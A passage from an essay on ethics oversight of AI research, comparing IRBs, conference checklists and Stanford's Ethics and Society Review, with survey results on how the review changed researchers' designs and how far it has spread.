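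Defenders of boards can reply that a board's most important effect leaves no record. A researcher who expects a board to refuse an abusive experiment will probably never propose it, so it won't appear among the board's rejections or in a count of injured patients. When a board persuades researchers to drop a dangerous procedure, the published study looks ordinary. Prunkl and colleagues cite several surveys in which people generally considered boards useful and necessary, despite complaints about bureaucracy and inconsistent decisions.

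The deterrence argument is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns studies that never took place. Researchers at Tuskegee withheld treatment for decades without an outside board to stop them. That doesn't prove that boards have prevented similar studies since, because laws, medical training and public attitudes changed too. The two views are also compatible, since a board could waste weeks on the consent form for a harmless questionnaire and still discourage someone from running a dangerous trial.

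There is less reason to think that conferences deter researchers. Rejection on ethical grounds can deter only researchers who expect it, and most authors in the 2020 survey thought that reviewers ignored their impact statements.

### Why much AI research falls outside

Whether a project needs IRB review depends first on whether it involves human subjects. UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Many boards, including Stanford's, conclude that research about an algorithm, rather than about people's behaviour, has no human subjects.

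Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 networking paper that shows how awkward the boundary can be. To study internet censorship, the researchers tested which websites could be reached from the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without those people's knowledge or consent. The research was about websites, but in some countries a request for a banned site could get the browser's owner into trouble. After long debates, the conference committee published the paper with a statement at the top noting the controversy.

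Public data creates a second gap. Information that anyone can see often doesn't count as private, and the Common Rule exempts some further uses of identifiable data that are publicly available. Many AI datasets consist of text, pictures or recordings from public websites, posted by people who never expected researchers to use them. The Parkinson's team could therefore avoid close review by taking recordings from a video-sharing site, but it would have needed approval to ask patients for recordings. The people in the videos would have less protection than those patients because the team hadn't asked them to take part.

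The third gap is in the kinds of harm that boards review. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Even if the Parkinson's team recruited its speakers properly, a board following the rule would not count the risk that insurers might one day screen callers with the model.

In *International scope of biomedical research ethics review*, Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) compared the rules in 22 countries. Eight require ethics committees to consider effects on society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. The stated purpose of the American rule is to keep speculation about distant risks from blocking beneficial research. Rothstein and colleagues add that the rule could also protect participants, because a board that weighed benefits to society might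 accept greater harm to the people in the study.

The contrast may be smaller in practice. In ten of the 13 permissive countries, Rothstein and colleagues inferred permission from broad wording and the absence of a ban. French committees are allowed to consider effects on society but don't commonly do so. In most of the countries, nobody knows how often or how rigorously committees discuss these effects, or whether any project changed as a result. So the comparison isn't evidence that lifting the American ban would make AI research safer.

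The federal regulations that require IRB review apply only to research with federal funding or research that supports an application to the FDA. A company that pays for its own AI research may set up a review board, but these rules don't require it to. One advantage of a conference checklist over IRBs is that the checklist covers such work if the company submits a paper.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

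In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to cover risks that IRBs leave out. The group persuaded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research at the university, to withhold grant money until researchers had completed the review. Most researchers depend on funding, so this condition let the ESR require reviews of projects that no other committee would see, since much AI research at Stanford needs no IRB approval.

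Applicants submit a statement of about a page with their proposal. In the first part, they describe risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the principles will affect their research design. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

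HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends those it wants to fund to the ethics panel. At least two panel members read each one, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The first panel included anthropologists, computer scientists, historians, philosophers and doctors. Each reader writes comments and privately rates their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the projects that worry its members most.

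All applicants receive the comments. Some also learn that the panel will recommend their project, while others have to reply. The panel's chairs then handle the discussion by email or in a meeting, partly to keep the panel's comments anonymous and avoid souring relations between colleagues. According to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision.

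### What the panel asked for

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. All six large projects and ten of the seed projects had to reply to the panel's comments, and three of the seed projects had to reply more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41.

One of the large projects aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked how the team would avoid replacing teachers and whose data it would collect. The panel also warned that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might learn to concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of data collection, and test the system on diverse groups. It said that solving the reward problem was a goal of the research,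 and promised to consult experts on educational equality.

A second team wanted to detect stress at work with sensors. In its statement, the team acknowledged that employers and repressive governments might misuse the technology, but offered little beyond a promise to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect its own data but did not address what a company might do with the finished product. The panel accepted a promise to explain the importance of the privacy features in every paper from the project. Even with funding at stake, the panel sometimes settled for more text, which is what NeurIPS ethics reviewers usually request.

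Bernstein and colleagues sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals by theme. They counted a risk raised by the panel only if the researchers had not already raised it.

| Theme | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Risks to participants, which IRBs cover | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
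| Misuse by governments or others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

When asked about society, many applicants discussed their study participants instead, as did the industry researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed. The panel found at least one risk that the applicants had not identified in 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without requiring a reply. The applicants had a prompt with examples, answered before they received their grants and wanted the money, but still overlooked these risks. A form alone would probably not have revealed them, however early the applicants completed it.

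The panel was better at finding problems than at solving them. It suggested specific ways to reduce a risk in only six projects, pointed researchers to earlier work in four, and proposed a collaborator in two. One researcher in medicine complained that the review didn't help with the hardest part, deciding how important each concern was.

### Whether researchers changed their designs

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed-grant researchers and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. The journal version, *Ethics and society review* (2021), gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. That range fits 15 out of 26 people, so the true share could be anywhere from well under half to about three quarters.

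In interviews with 16 researchers, the effect looked smaller. Four named a specific change they had made, and two of them called their changes significant. One team working on sensors in buildings was considering making privacy the central question of its research, with buildings as just one application. Another researcher changed how the project involved local experts. Six more were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to shape it. Five said the review had changed nothing.

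The remaining researcher thought the review could have led to changes, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already complete. This is only one case, but it is direct evidence that timing matters, because the researcher was willing to listen to a relevant concern that came too late to act on.

The study had no control group and no measurement from before the review, as Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge. Some researchers might have made the same changes anyway. A few said they had applied to HAI partly because it had an ethics review, so they probably cared more about ethics than most. The researchers also knew that the team evaluating the review had run it, and many would want HAI's money again. Using interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme reduced this problem but couldn't remove it. The interviews ended in February 2021, too soon to show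 whether anyone had kept their promises.

Stanford could get better evidence without excusing anyone from the review. Among projects of middling concern, the panel could choose at random which teams must discuss their plans and which only receive written comments. A year later, judges who don't know which group a project was in could compare it with its original proposal. Detecting a rise from 25% to 50% in the share of projects that changed their design would take about 55 projects per group, by the formula used earlier for checklist trials. That is feasible, but it would take several years at the rate Stanford reviews projects.

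### Growth since the first year

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for grants worth more than $67 million, according to a letter to the National Science Foundation from scholars who run the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, and loss of privacy in 45%. NeurIPS authors mentioned bias or fairness in 24% of their 2020 statements and privacy in 19%. Part of that gap must come from differences between the projects, since NeurIPS publishes much more theory, but the Stanford figures also include risks that the panel noticed and the researchers did not.

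During the review of a planned AI tool for diagnosing cancer, a concern arose that insurers could use it to deny coverage. The student on the Parkinson's team wrote down a very similar risk, but nobody read it.

In another case, a team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor who used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. In response, they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for advice. The panel then developed its own framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

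The letter describes the process as coaching, whereas in the first year panel members tended to act like reviewers of a paper. It gives no new figure for how many researchers changed their designs, so its claim that the review influences researchers' later projects is still unproven.

The requirement remains in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000. Applicants must submit a one-page statement, and the panel's recommendation is among the selection criteria. Winners must submit a final report on their findings, impact, plans and publications, but the call doesn't require them to say whether they kept the promises in their statement. In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were arranging annual updates on this. Such updates would be easy to request and would provide the evidence that the first study lacked.

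It is less clear how far the idea has spread. Stanford University (2023) reported that other schools on its campus were exploring the review and that several major technology companies, which it did not name, were using it as a model. *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations* proposes something similar for researchers who test social programmes, with an outside committee that would assess the risks before a programme starts and keep watching as it runs. Researchers could overrule the committee, but they would have to explain in their publications where they had departed from its advice.

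### Timing, dialogue and leverage

The Stanford review and a conference checklist ask similar questions, but under very different conditions.

| | IRB | Stanford review | Conference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers answer | Before collecting data | Before receiving the grant | When submitting the paper |
| Main concern | Participants | Society | Reproducibility, data, ethics and risk |
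| Who replies | The board | At least two panel members | Usually nobody |
| What a bad answer can cost | Permission to start | The grant, or a delay to it | Rarely, publication |

Early timing alone doesn't explain the Stanford results. The nanoscience applicants in Owen and Goldberg's experiment also answered at the grant stage, and most listed only minor hazards. The Stanford researchers had a panel from other disciplines to point out what they had missed, and they knew the panel would read their answers. One engineer recalled that the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to be "embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms".

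Tying the review to funding brought in researchers who might otherwise have skipped it. Among those whose projects passed without a reply, 37% said they would go through the review again only if they had to. Everyone who had to discuss their project with the panel said they would go through it again voluntarily. This suggests that the extra round was not mainly a burden, though the number of people was small.

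One of them, an engineer, did find it a burden, and felt that the last round of questions was never going to change the design and that the panel "just wanted us to have a response". Other researchers worried about giving such a panel the power to reject projects. One feared that funders would combine scientific merit and social good into a single score. Another argued that a panel shouldn't have much authority unless it also took the blame when a project it had approved caused harm. Most of those interviewed still thought the panel should be able to refuse an especially bad proposal, preferably after giving the researchers a chance to revise it.

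Conferences would struggle to copy the dialogue. The Stanford panel handled about 160 proposals in roughly five years, and NeurIPS now receives more than a hundred times that many papers in a single year. Bernstein and colleagues think staff or junior researchers could screen out about half of Stanford's proposals before they reach the faculty, but half of NeurIPS's submissions would still be far too many to review this way.

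Funders and employers are better placed to review research ethics because they make fewer decisions and make them earlier. Researchers at Stanford can still seek funding elsewhere, which protects their academic freedom but also lets them avoid the ethics panel. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that company managers could require a similar review when approving new staff or interns. Another natural point for review would be when a team requests the large amount of computing power it needs to train a big model.

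A conference could then ask authors whether anyone had reviewed the project before it began, what they had promised, and whether they had kept those promises. Reviewers could check the paper against the promises, which is easier than judging a prediction about society. But the conference could not fairly require earlier review for publication, because access to review boards varies so much between countries. For that reason, Luccioni and colleagues did not require even IRB approval at NeurIPS in 2022.
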